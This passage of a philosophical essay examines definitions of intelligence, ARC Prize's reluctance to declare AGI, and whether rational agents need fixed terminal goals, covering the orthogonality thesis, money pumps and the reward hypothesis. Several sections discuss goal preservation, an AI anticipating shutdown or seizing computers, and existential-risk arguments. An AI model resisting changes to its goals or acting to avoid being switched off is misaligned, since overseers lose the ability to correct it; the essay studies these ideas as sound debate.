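In the 1990s, long before ARC-AGI, the computer scientist Pei Wang defined intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. An intelligent system, in this sense, has finite memory and processing power, has to respond in time, and must be open to problems that nobody prepared it for. AIXI, the agent at the top of Legg and Hutter's scale, has no such limits, so it is not intelligent by Wang's definition.

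Wang and Chollet both separate intelligence from skill, so a beginner can be highly intelligent and still perform badly. But Chollet's formula would give the same score to two systems that learned equally well from the same information, even if one took a second and the other a century. Wang would not consider them equally intelligent, because the slow one could not cope with a changing world.

Wang's definition also makes the standard harness more important. A player who cannot keep everything must decide what is worth remembering, which Wang considers a central part of intelligence rather than a nuisance in the test. Astra played the games much worse when it had to make those decisions through its own notes. A defender of the adapter could answer that summarising old material is also a way of coping with limited memory, and that people do not write down their thoughts after every move either.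 This disagreement is again about what counts as part of the system.

### Whether ARC Prize moved the bar

In 2025, while ARC Prize was still developing the games, its web page *ARC-AGI-3* presented them as the first test of human-like intelligence in AI. The page added that people could declare AGI once a system matched "the learning efficiency of humans". ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* defines AGI in the same way. When ARC Prize published its data on human players in 2026, it wrote: "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." In September, Astra beat the human baseline in those games, but ARC Prize declined to call it AGI. Someone could understandably accuse the organisation of changing its standard.

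ARC Prize responds that it made clear at the launch that a saturated benchmark would not be "proof of achieving AGI". The announcement of 25 March contains no such warning, though ARC Prize may have given it elsewhere. Its main reason for not treating saturation as proof is that the games have a narrow format, rules that involve no chance, and closed-ended goals, whereas the real world is messier and has no fixed list of goals. Mike Knoop, who co-founded ARC Prize with Chollet, said "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The organisation is now considering tests of open-ended innovation.

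This answer is mostly consistent with the definition. A system that matched people's learning efficiency would be an AGI, but the definition covers any skill that a person can learn, and 135 grid games are a small and unusual sample of those skills. The games can therefore show that a system is not yet an AGI, but not that it is one. The publicity was less careful. It described the games as a measure of human-like intelligence and the human data as proof that AGI had not been reached, which gave readers some reason to expect an announcement of AGI when a machine did better than the people.

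Chollet also said in December 2024 that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI. No single benchmark could show that this has happened. By this standard, ARC Prize is right to respond to each solved test by looking for another gap between human and AI abilities, which the *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls "definitionally a moving target".

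A failure to find a task that is easy for people and hard for a machine might only mean that the designers had run out of ideas. A machine with one odd weakness would fail the test, however quickly it learned everything else. People would fail the reverse test, since some tasks are easy for a computer and hard for a person. Chollet's example of a human limit is multiplying two ten-digit numbers in one's head.

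## The argument that rationality requires a fixed terminal goal

Every test described so far measures how well a system achieves a goal it was given. But if intelligence is success at goals, an agent outside a test would need goals of its own. People sometimes conclude that a rational agent must have a terminal goal, meaning one pursued for its own sake, and that it cannot rationally let this goal change. If they are right, a benchmark with a fixed goal is a fair model of how any intelligent agent works, but otherwise it may leave out part of intelligence, namely deciding what to aim at.

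### From Hume to the orthogonality thesis

Instrumental rationality means choosing effective means to whatever goals one has. The view that reason does only this owes much to the philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. Someone who believes that it is raining will not take an umbrella unless she also wants to stay dry. Hume also complained that writers on morality slip from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on a reference site about AI, illustrates the gap with the weather. A person can see through the window that the sun is shining, but to conclude that she ought to go outside, she also has to think that being warm is better than being cold.

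Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, applied a similar idea to machines. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal (his term for a terminal goal). For example, a superintelligent machine's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general".

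Bostrom notes that a very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and that a mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long. His thesis is also about what is logically possible, so it does not imply that engineers could easily give a machine any goal. It does not cover every sense of rationality either. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pain in the normal way unless it falls on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit considered this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be excellent at planning and therefore highly intelligent.

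The main argument for the thesis is that working out how to achieve something does not require wanting it. Arbital gives the example of aliens who pay a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make many paperclips, so a machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake could use the same reasoning. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, adds that anyone who thinks some ordinary goal is incompatible with high intelligence must believe that a human society with a million years and huge resources would fail to build an efficient machine with that goal.

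Armstrong writes that the orthogonality thesis, "taken literally, is false", because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as the goal of being much less efficient. He excludes these, along with goals too complicated for the agent to use. He also limits the thesis to which combinations of goal and intelligence can exist, not how either might change over time. A highly intelligent agent that pursued cups on Monday and paperclips on Tuesday would not contradict it. The thesis therefore does not imply that an intelligent agent has to keep its goal.

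### The argument in premises

To reach that conclusion, one has to add some decision theory:

1. A rational agent chooses whatever maximises the expected value of its utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes to represent its preferences.
2. The utility function expresses the agent's terminal goals.
3. An agent whose terminal goals change acts against itself.
4. Therefore, a rational agent keeps its terminal goals fixed.

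People usually defend the first premise with a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The theorem assumes four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
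- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble that might yield A to an otherwise identical gamble that might yield B with the same probability.

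Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function *u* such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility,

*p*₁*u*(*x*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*x*₂) + … + *p*ₙ*u*(*x*ₙ),

where *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the outcomes and *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are their probabilities.

Suppose Clara prefers a week by the sea to a week in the mountains, and a week in the mountains to a week at home. The scale is arbitrary, so let the sea be worth 1 and home 0. If she is indifferent between the mountains and a gamble with a 70% chance of the sea and a 30% chance of home, the mountains are worth 0.7. The theorem implies that she would rather go to the mountains than toss a coin between the sea and home, which is worth only 0.5.

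### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem supports the first premise only for agents that satisfy the axioms, and philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires all of them. Completeness is often disputed, since a person may have no settled preference between two careers without finding them equally good. Even an agent that satisfies all four axioms only chooses *as if* it were maximising a function, and does not have to calculate anything.

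This makes the second premise doubtful. Armstrong distinguishes a utility function that a programmer writes into a machine from one that only summarises preferences the agent already has. The programmer's function specifies a goal, but Clara's doesn't, because the number 0.7 is the same whether she loves mountains for their own sake or goes there because the air is good for her asthma. Armstrong points out that humans and neural networks are not built around a separate utility function, so any they have only summarises their preferences.

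The theorem also concerns an agent's preferences at a single time. If the mountains are worth 0.7 to Clara in June and 0.2 in July, her preferences can satisfy every axiom in both months. No axiom relates her preferences in June to those in July, so changing her mind doesn't violate any of them.

Including dates in the outcomes might extend the theorem so that one function covers both months. But that function could value mountains highly in June and little in July, so Clara could follow a single fixed function while her holiday plans change. Such a function rules out very little. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* proves that if an agent can care about which option it chooses as well as what happens afterwards, each option is the only rational choice under infinitely many possible sets of desires.

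### Paying to swap and swap back

The third premise needs an argument about what happens over time. The usual one is the money pump, a series of trades that each look good to the agent but together leave it poorer. The standard example is an agent with circular preferences. It prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 for each improvement. If it swaps A for C, then C for B, then B for A, it ends up with what it had at the start and has lost $3.

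A similar pump works on an agent whose preferences are in perfect order each day but change overnight:

| | Preference that day | Trade | Holding after the trade | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | A | $100 |
| Monday | B over A | Pays $1 to swap A for B | B | $99 |
| Tuesday | A over B | Pays $1 to swap B for A | A | $98 |

If she had refused both trades, she would have A and $100. Someone who repeated this pair of trades every week would lose $104 a year.

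Paying to switch from A to B and then back to A shows a mistake only under certain conditions, even though it looks self-defeating. One of these conditions is that having B in the meantime was worth nothing. A woman who moves from a village to a city at 20 and back at 60 pays for two moves and ends up where she began, but she has had 40 years in the city.

Another condition is that the agent does not foresee the change. If she knows on Monday that she will pay to get A back on Tuesday, she can see that making the first trade leaves her with A and $98, while refusing it leaves her with A and $100. She will refuse if she cares only about what she ends up with. Gallow describes predicting one's later choices and taking them into account as the orthodox view of how to make a series of decisions. If she could not have predicted the change, neither trade was a mistake when she made it.

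The money pump also works only if the dealer knows how the person's preferences will change. Bostrom makes a similar point about beliefs that break the rules of probability. A bookmaker can offer a person with such beliefs a set of bets that is certain to lose, but people who don't expect to meet such a bookmaker have little reason to make all their beliefs follow those rules. Similarly, people whose preferences change seem to have little reason to keep them constant if they don't expect to meet a dealer who can exploit the changes.

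If Ann had made Monday's trade and Ben had made Tuesday's, the dealer would still be $2 richer, and nobody would call either of them irrational. A defender of the third premise can answer that here one person makes both trades and bears the whole loss. The defender can add that the money pump for circular preferences also takes time, so anyone who treats each day's self as a separate agent would have to excuse the circular trader too. However, the circular trader's preferences are faulty before she trades, because no ranking of A, B and C fits them even at a single moment. The agent in the table has no such fault on either day.

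Some changes of preference are harder to justify. Suppose an agent values a sum of money at its amount divided by (1 + the number of days until it arrives). Today it values $50 in 10 days at 50/11, or about 4.5, and $80 in 11 days at 80/12, or about 6.7, so it plans to wait for the $80. On the tenth day, it values the $50 at 50 and the $80 at only 80/2 = 40, so it takes the $50, even though it has learned nothing new. The agent would therefore pay today to commit itself to the $80 and pay again on the tenth day to undo that commitment.

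*Against discount rates*, an essay on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, warns that goals like these "force you to wage war against your future selves". Only exponential discounting avoids the problem. If each day's delay cuts the value of money by 10%, $80 a day later is always worth $72 on the earlier day, so an agent prefers it to $50 however far away the two dates are. The agent that cannot stick to its plan predictably acts against itself, but this is a fault in how it compares dates, and not every change of goal involves that fault.

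### Why an agent might protect its goals

Bostrom has a better argument for keeping goals, which does not depend on a dealer trading with the agent. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so it has an instrumental reason to prevent them from changing. He calls this goal-content integrity, and other writers call it goal preservation. The argument applies only to terminal goals, since an intelligent agent will drop an instrumental goal as soon as it finds a better way to achieve its terminal goals.

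Arbital illustrates the argument with a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi refuses the pill because he does not want anyone murdered and expects that he would commit murders after taking it. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) applies the same reasoning to a machine that wants only paperclips and considers whether protecting ecosystems might be a better goal. The machine decides by asking which goal would lead to more paperclips.

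Suppose this machine makes 10 paperclips a day for 10 days, but could rewrite its goal after the first day and spend the other nine making 10 cups a day. By its present goal, keeping the goal is worth 100 and switching is worth 10. Now suppose it instead scored each day by whatever goal it would have on that day. Both plans would then be worth 100, and it would have no reason to refuse the change. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* writes the two ways of scoring as sums, which without their probabilities are

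Σ *V*₀(*s*ₜ) and Σ *V*ₜ(*s*ₜ).

Here *s*ₜ is the state of the world at time *t*, *V*₀ is how the agent values states now, and *V*ₜ is how it will value them at time *t*. The commenter points out that an agent that used the second sum would want to give itself a very easy goal immediately.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) analyses this problem formally and concludes that an agent's ability to modify itself is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of doing so and judges the future by its current utility function. Goal preservation therefore follows from this way of evaluating the future, which maximising utility does not by itself require.

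Even an agent that judges everything by its present goals sometimes has good reason to change them. Bostrom lists four kinds of case:

- Other people may trust an agent more if they can see that it has adopted keeping its promises as a final goal.
- Others may care what its goals are, and it may want to please or frustrate them.
- It may have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate.
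- Part of its utility function may cost more to store than it is ever likely to be worth.

In Gallow's own example, an agent faces two buttons and wants only to press the left one as often as possible. Pressing either button makes it want only to press the other. If it acts on each new desire, it alternates and presses the left button five times out of ten. If it preserves its original goal by never pressing the left button, it gets no left presses at all.

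Gallow also asks how likely an agent is to keep its desires when we know nothing about them. In one decision, the agent can keep its desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make it choose *a*. There are three possible results: keeping its desires and getting *a*, keeping them and getting *b*, and changing them and getting *a*. If the agent's liking for each result is an independent random draw from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be its favourite, so the agent keeps its desires with a probability of two-thirds. Gallow expects that agents would also tend to keep their desires in many other decisions, though in this one the agent would still change them a third of the time.

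Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality never requires an agent to preserve its goals. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take suitable means to the goals it has, and an agent that has abandoned a goal no longer has that goal to neglect. In the LessWrong discussion, Southan grants that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it and is usually rational, and claims only that abandoning a goal does not violate a requirement of instrumental rationality.

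A critic in that discussion answers with a simplified version of an example from the paper. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. The critic says that she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still has the goal then and is giving up a necessary means to it. Southan and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that an agent may set itself up to fail at a goal it will no longer have when it fails.

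Who is right seems to depend on what Marian wants. If she wants the wall to be blue, the critic has the better argument, because an unfinished wall is a bad result by the standard she uses when she decides. If she wants only to paint for as long as she feels like painting, she is no worse off when the desire goes away. Bostrom's argument works for goals like the first, which are about how the world turns out.

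### Three claims about fixed goals

The argument for a fixed terminal goal draws some of its appeal from two more modest claims. The first is that an agent's goals must be consistent with one another at any given time. The axioms state this requirement precisely, and the money pump shows what can go wrong when preferences are circular. The second is that an agent has a reason to protect its current goals. Bostrom's argument supports this claim for goals about the future, although other reasons can outweigh the reason to protect them.

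Neither claim implies that a rational agent's goals may never change. Bostrom mentions people who do not particularly like children but decide to have one, expecting to love the child for its own sake once it arrives. Their goals can be consistent before and after the birth, and they choose the change knowingly. Calling them irrational requires a further premise that prohibits such changes, and neither the theorem nor the money pump supplies one.

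### Cups, paperclips and New Year's Eve

The LessWrong post *Terminal goal vs intelligence* uses a change of goal to argue against the orthogonality thesis. In its example, a superintelligent agent has the terminal goal of producing cups, but knows that on New Year's Eve this goal will change to producing paperclips. Its only available action is to start a paperclip factory. The post offers three possible answers for when the agent will do so: when 1 January 2025 begins, now, or at some other time.

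The author defines intelligence as the ability to steer the future towards desired outcomes. The agent wants cups now but knows that it will want paperclips from January, so the author argues that the intelligent choice is to start the factory now. The author expects believers in the orthogonality thesis to wait until midnight instead, because an agent that wants cups does not care about paperclips. The author concludes that intelligence can conflict with a terminal goal, which the thesis supposedly rules out.

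One commenter objects that "time-inconsistent terminal goals (utility function) are irrational." The commenter accepts that instrumental goals can rationally change when circumstances or beliefs do, but says that terminal goals that can change arbitrarily are incompatible with rationality in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense. The author replies that an agent has no control over its terminal goal, so a change in that goal cannot make the agent irrational. The author also asks why an intelligent agent should follow the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, since it assumes that the agent knows every possible outcome and its probability.

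The author is right that a change of goal need not be irrational, and the reply about control is good when the change simply happens to the agent. The commenter expects too much of the theorem, which involves no comparison between December's preferences and January's. The commenter's own alternative description shows this, because a consistent preference for cups before 1 January and paperclips afterwards would be acceptable. As another commenter puts it, the agent then has one unchanging goal, "cups until 2025, thenceforth paperclips".

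With that combined goal, the agent should start the factory early enough to have paperclips when it wants them. If it cares only about cups until the change, it has no reason to start or avoid starting the factory in December, because its only action doesn't affect the number of cups. If it also wants cups in January, it has a reason to prevent the change, but the thought experiment gives it no way to do that.

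None of these answers contradicts the orthogonality thesis, since each combines high intelligence with some goal. The supposed conflict comes from the word "desired" in the definition of intelligence. In December the agent knows that it will desire paperclips, but it does not desire them yet.

In the longer exchange under *Terminal goal vs Intelligence*, the author proposes a different standard of rationality, under which people who do not know which option is best, but may find out later, should choose the one that leaves them most free to change their decision. Gallow finds a similar tendency in agents with fixed desires. Suppose an agent can take only one of five prizes, offered on successive days. If its desires are random, it has a four in five chance of preferring a later prize and so waiting on the first day. Unlike the author's agent, which waits to find out what is worth wanting,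 this agent waits for a prize it already knows it wants.

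## The case that rational agents can revise their goals or do without them

An agent that knows exactly what it wants only has to work out how to get it, but people are often less sure. They may want a good career without having decided whether that means money, interesting work or time for their children, and they sometimes lose interest in something they had planned for years. Some philosophers think reasoning can also help people decide what to want. Others argue that a rational agent needs no terminal goal at all.

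### Working out what one wants

Hume's followers hold that people can reason about means but not about final ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* describes a difficulty for this view. Many people want to be loyal to their friends without knowing quite what loyalty requires. Until they decide what it requires, they can't choose means to loyalty or rank outcomes by it.

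Suppose a friend asks Nadia to recommend his weak novel to her publisher. She should recommend it if loyalty means doing what friends ask, but if it means looking after their interests, she might tell him which chapters to rewrite. She can't decide which kind of loyalty she wants by predicting the consequences, because the two kinds rank the same consequences differently. The philosopher Henry Richardson defended reasoning about ends in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994). In *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, he proposes that people should make an end specific in whatever way best fits all their other ends. Nadia also values honesty, so looking after her friend's interests fits better. Richardson extends the method to ultimate ends.

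Nadia did rely on ends she already had, as a Humean can point out, but she finished with a more definite aim than she started with, and she had reasons for it. The method's real weakness is that nobody has a clear standard for when such reflection has succeeded, or even ended.

Even the rule that people should take the means to their ends lets them give up an end. Many philosophers think the rule requires only that ends and means fit together, so someone who intends to run a marathon but refuses to train can satisfy it by training or by dropping the marathon. Adopting an end doesn't seem enough to create a reason to pursue it, since she could then give herself a reason to count grains of sand just by deciding to count them.

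It is harder to explain how someone can rationally come to value something new. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard considers students who take a class to learn to appreciate classical music. Such a student would have no reason to keep listening after the exam if she cared only about her grade, and she would not need the class if she already loved the music. Callard argues that the student acts for a value she only partly grasps, and knows that she will understand her reasons better later. The philosopher Elijah Millgram argues that people can learn from experience what is worth wanting. If the student listens more closely each week and misses the music when she is busy, she has some evidence that it is worth her time.

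She learned to recognise the kind of richness music produces only by listening to it. This counts against the objection that her terminal goal was always a rich life and she merely discovered that music was a means to it. An objector can still insist that the goal never changed, but it is then so vague that much of her reasoning consists of specifying it.

### Whether a capable machine needs one fixed goal

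People may revise their goals even if machines do not. In 2022, the blogger nostalgebraist asked on LessWrong why so many people assumed that an AGI would optimise for a fixed goal, with all its other abilities serving that goal. Humans are highly capable, and most do not seem to work this way.

A common answer, goal preservation, explains why a machine with a fixed goal would keep it, but not why it would have one to begin with.

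In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Olle Häggström suggests instead that people try out one life goal after another because they don't know what they ultimately want, so their flexibility may be a sign of confusion rather than greater intelligence. His human example of a machine's single-mindedness is a heroin addict who robs his mother to pay for the next shot. The example hardly helps his case, since few people would say that the addict sees most clearly what he wants from life. Häggström also grants that humans may have no final goals.

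The best reason to expect fixed goals comes from how developers train AI. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, points to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximize a numerical reward that the developer chooses. The system can become very good at this even when the reward makes no sense. Some game-playing programs have learned to move in circles forever because this earned points. If the reward determines a system's final goal, making the system cleverer will not change that goal.

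Dung leaves two gaps in this argument. Perhaps only some rewards can produce the abilities needed for a wide range of real-world tasks, and the argument may not apply to systems trained in other ways. So nostalgebraist's question is partly about training methods, and analysing what "capable" means is not enough to answer it.

### Promoting mathematics mathematically

*After Orthogonality*, Peli Grietzer's essay in The Gradient, makes the boldest claim, that rational people don't have goals and instead try to act well within practices such as mathematics, friendship and art. A practice here is a network of actions, habits, standards and resources in which good actions tend to lead to more good actions.

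Grietzer's main example draws on the mathematician Terence Tao. Tao observes that mathematics can be good in many ways, such as by solving a problem or clarifying an argument, and that work that is good in one way tends to lead to work that is good in others. The best work continues a larger story and helps others continue it. A mathematician who picks a problem because it seems to be "on to something" helps future mathematics by doing good mathematics now.

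It is hard to say which part of this is her goal. If she values the work only as a means, it is unclear what it is a means to, apart from more mathematics. If she values only the activity, it becomes a ritual, but mathematicians clearly want to advance their subject. Grietzer answers that she values the work in both ways at once, and sums this up as "promote *x* *x*-ingly". She promotes mathematics mathematically, as a kind person promotes kindness kindly.

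The formula rules out some effective shortcuts. A scientist who cared only about spreading the truth might use bribery or fraud, while one who promotes science scientifically publishes her work and lets others judge it. Someone willing to use any means to become a great actor might first become president of the United States, because famous directors would then want to work with her. In Grietzer's alternative, she starts at a regional theatre, acts well and attracts better directors.

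Grietzer also turns the formula into a rule for choosing between actions. For kindness, the rule is

score of an act = *f*(kindness of the act) + *g*(kindness expected from the agent later),

where both *f* and *g* have upper limits and the limit on *g* is lower. Suppose *f* cannot exceed 10 and *g* cannot exceed 3:

| Act | *f* | *g* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend the day with a sick friend | 9 | 1 | 10 |
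| Visit briefly, then train as a counsellor | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Rob a stranger to fund years of charity work | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The agent gives up a little kindness today for much more later. But it will not commit the robbery, because future kindness can never add more than 3 points.

Grietzer admits some awkward cases. If a billionaire promised $100 billion to mathematics on condition that a leading mathematician did some long division by hand, doing the division would be the most useful act, but it would not be the best mathematics. The limits of a practice are also unclear. A machine devoted to mathematics may be doing mathematics when it searches for new papers, but it could also claim to be doing so when it seizes the world's computers. Grietzer relies partly on virtues such as kindness and honesty to rule that out.

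The example of the mathematician shows that someone can rationally care about an activity and its future without treating either as merely a means to the other, but not that rational people have no goals. A person with a toothache, for instance, has the goal of stopping the pain and will accept any safe treatment that works.

### Whether a utility function explains anything

Grietzer's rule for kindness is itself a utility function. If a utility function can describe the mathematician too, perhaps she has a terminal goal after all, which is to maximise that function. The Gradient's essay concedes that such functions exist but calls them unnatural-looking.

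It is easy to construct a reward or utility function that an agent's existing behaviour maximises. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give a recipe in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) for any agent that always takes the same action in the same situation. The agent gets a reward of +1 for that action and −1 for any other, so it maximises its reward by behaving as it already does. Armstrong makes the more general point that any agent that takes a finite number of decisions can be seen as maximising some utility function.

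Any sequence of actions maximises some utility function. If a man leaves a party, turns left, turns right and walks into a pond, a function that assigns +1 to each of these actions makes him a perfect maximiser. If he had turned right and gone home, another function would have fitted just as well. Neither function predicts what he will do at the next corner or gives grounds for saying that he made a mistake. Maximising some function is therefore a requirement that nobody could violate, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such a requirement is not really a requirement.

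Other descriptions in terms of goals do explain behaviour, unlike the list of rewards for the man at the pond, which only repeats what he did. The description "It is trying to win" predicts a chess program's moves in positions the program has never met, and we would have reason to reject it if the program threw away won games. The description is informative because it is short, covers new cases and could turn out to be wrong.

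Grietzer distinguishes the two kinds of agent by comparing two complete histories of the world that differ only in whether the agent performs a certain act. An agent that cares about outcomes values the two histories almost equally, but one that cares about acting kindly may value them very differently. The two agents will behave differently when a cruel act would have good results, and saying that both maximise something hides this difference. So the objection is mathematically correct, but it does not show that the mathematician chooses her actions as means to a separate end.

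### When a goal can be written as a reward

Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence tests agents by their rewards, and any such test raises the question of whether rewards can represent every goal. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. If he is right, a test based on rewards could in principle include any goal.

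In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out the conditions under which a goal can be expressed as maximizing total reward. They represent a goal as preferences among histories, which are sequences of everything an agent observes and does. If the preferences satisfy the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, a suitable reward always exists, because the reward for each step can be the amount by which that step changes the utility of the whole history. But calculating that reward may require remembering everything that has happened.

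A reward that depends only on the latest step requires a fifth axiom, which they call temporal *γ*-indifference. They proved that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some utility function represents them and has the form

*u*(*t* · *h*) = *r*(*t*) + *γ*(*t*) × *u*(*h*).

Here *t* is the first step and *h* is the history that follows it. The step's reward is *r*(*t*), and *γ*(*t*) is a number from 0 to 1 that discounts what comes afterwards. A first step can therefore shrink or eliminate the differences in value between later histories, but it cannot reverse the ranking of those histories.

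Some ordinary goals break this condition. Lena wants variety, so she prefers noodles the day after curry and curry the day after noodles. No fixed rewards for the two dishes can produce this pattern, because each dish would have to be worth more than the other. A designer can solve the problem by making today's reward depend on yesterday's dinner as well as today's.

Other goals violate one of the original four axioms. Suppose a taxi company wants the fastest service it can offer with an average safety score of at least zero:

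| Plan | Speed | Safety | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | Yes |
| B | 10 | −2 | No |
| C | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| A or C, by coin toss | 2.5 | 1 | Yes |
| B or C, by coin toss | 5 | 0 | Yes |

The company prefers A to B, but prefers the coin toss with B to the coin toss with A. This violates independence, so no single reward can represent the company's goal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that accepting the reward hypothesis also excludes goals that cannot be compared. A judge who cannot rank justice against mercy, and does not consider them equally good, has no complete set of preferences to turn into a reward.

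Bowling and colleagues show which preferences a reward can express, without confirming or refuting the hypothesis outright. They take those preferences as given, so their theorem does not imply that a rational agent must keep them. The theorem also covers cases where the preferences belong to a designer, who rewards the agent for behaving as the designer wants.

### Two meanings of "intelligence"

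Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that a well-known case for fearing AI relies on two meanings of "intelligence". Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control. Its second is the orthogonality thesis, which says that such an AI could have almost any goal. It concludes that the AI might wipe out humanity. Müller and Cannon think the first premise is about general intelligence, meaning the kind humans have but more of it, while the second is about instrumental intelligence, or skill at achieving a given goal. They accept both premises in those senses but say the conclusion does not follow.

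Müller and Cannon think that using one meaning of intelligence throughout does not help. People can reflect on their goals and change them, so a machine with greater general intelligence should be able to do so too, and the orthogonality thesis would need new arguments. A machine with only instrumental intelligence might be like AlphaGo, which never considers anything beyond the Go board. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it could bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can think of bribery could not also think that some things are more important than winning at Go. An adult playing chess with a young child, for example, may decide that the point is for both to enjoy themselves, and let the child win.

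Häggström replies that being able to consider a thought is different from accepting it. A superintelligent machine could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, and its intelligence would lead it to reject the idea. It could also consider whether killing everyone would be bad. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", it may correctly conclude that killing everyone would not be bad. If "bad" means "causes suffering", it may agree that it would be bad but not care.

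Dung similarly distinguishes understanding morality from being motivated to act morally. *Orthogonality*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that a superintelligence could "ace a written exam on ethics" without acting on its answers.

These replies largely answer the argument about danger, because a machine could foresee that someone might switch it off and still have no motive to change its goal. They do less to show that general intelligence is only instrumental. Armstrong explicitly uses "intelligence" to mean efficiency, or instrumental rationality. Häggström cannot think of any part of intelligence that does not serve some goal, but his defense of this view makes counterexamples hard to find. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why a paperclip machine couldn't discover a worthier goal, Häggström answered that its goal must then have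 been to make paperclips only until it found something worthier. The same answer could be given for almost any change of mind, and Häggström admits that it is somewhat circular.

Critics have also tried to connect intelligence with values through evolution. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive, so evolved intelligence always involves values. This may be true of animals, but engineers do not have to copy evolution when they build machines. Dung reasonably expects critics who argue this way to show that some problem-solving abilities require particular goals.

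Moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, offers another argument that intelligence could lead to good goals. Häggström points out that the argument also requires that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover those truths, and that knowing them would make it act on them. In a 2020 survey cited by Dung, 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% said the same of moral internalism, which in its strong form holds that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right has some motivation to do it. Dung argues that even strong internalism would not prevent a disaster. If a machine said that killing was wrong and then killed everyone, an internalist could conclude that it had never made a sincere moral judgement.

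### Finding the goal and judging it

A benchmark gives machines little occasion to revise their goals, because its designers have already chosen the goal. This is true even of ARC-AGI-3, where players must discover the goal themselves. ARC Prize lists "goal-setting" among the abilities the games test, but defines it as identifying target states when rewards are rare. Players get no credit for judging whether those states are worth achieving.

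Someone can be good at discovering other people's goals without being good at judging whether those goals are worth pursuing. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed that machines should try to learn what people want and remain uncertain about it, so that they have a reason to ask. Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, consider this an improvement on machines with fixed objectives, but object that people sometimes want things that are not good. Suppose a lender asks a machine to find more customers. The machine may correctly work out that the lender wants as many new loans as possible, including loans to people who cannot repay them, but it still has to judge whether to help. Wright and Sparks think that a machine that cannot respond to reasons for or against helping is not really intelligent, however well it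 satisfies people's preferences.

*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) reserves "intelligence" for pursuing a goal and calls the ability to question the goal "wisdom". Whether anyone tests this ability matters more than what it is called, and the paper notes that intelligence has benchmarks, whereas the evidence about wisdom comes at best from individual cases.

This is hard to test with a score. Evaluators could let a machine choose its own project and ask judges to rate the choice. But a machine that had learned what the judges liked could get full marks by choosing that, and would then be inferring a goal again. Teachers have the same trouble with students who write whatever the examiner wants to read. They can ask a student to defend her choice, or see whether she sticks to it when doing so lowers her mark, but if they scored these checks by a fixed rule, students would soon learn which answers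 to give there too.

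## What it shows when a benchmark is solved

When a machine gets top marks on a test that people took as a sign of intelligence, the result has three possible explanations. The machine may have the ability the test was meant to measure. The test may have been a poor proxy that a machine can pass without the ability. Or people may have changed their idea of the ability, so that passing no longer counts. Chess is the oldest case, and it gives some support to each explanation.

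### What chess was supposed to require

In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Chess looked like a good choice because players use many abilities at once. In *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win*, Newell (1972) listed reasoning, search, perception, memory, planning and several kinds of learning, including study from books.

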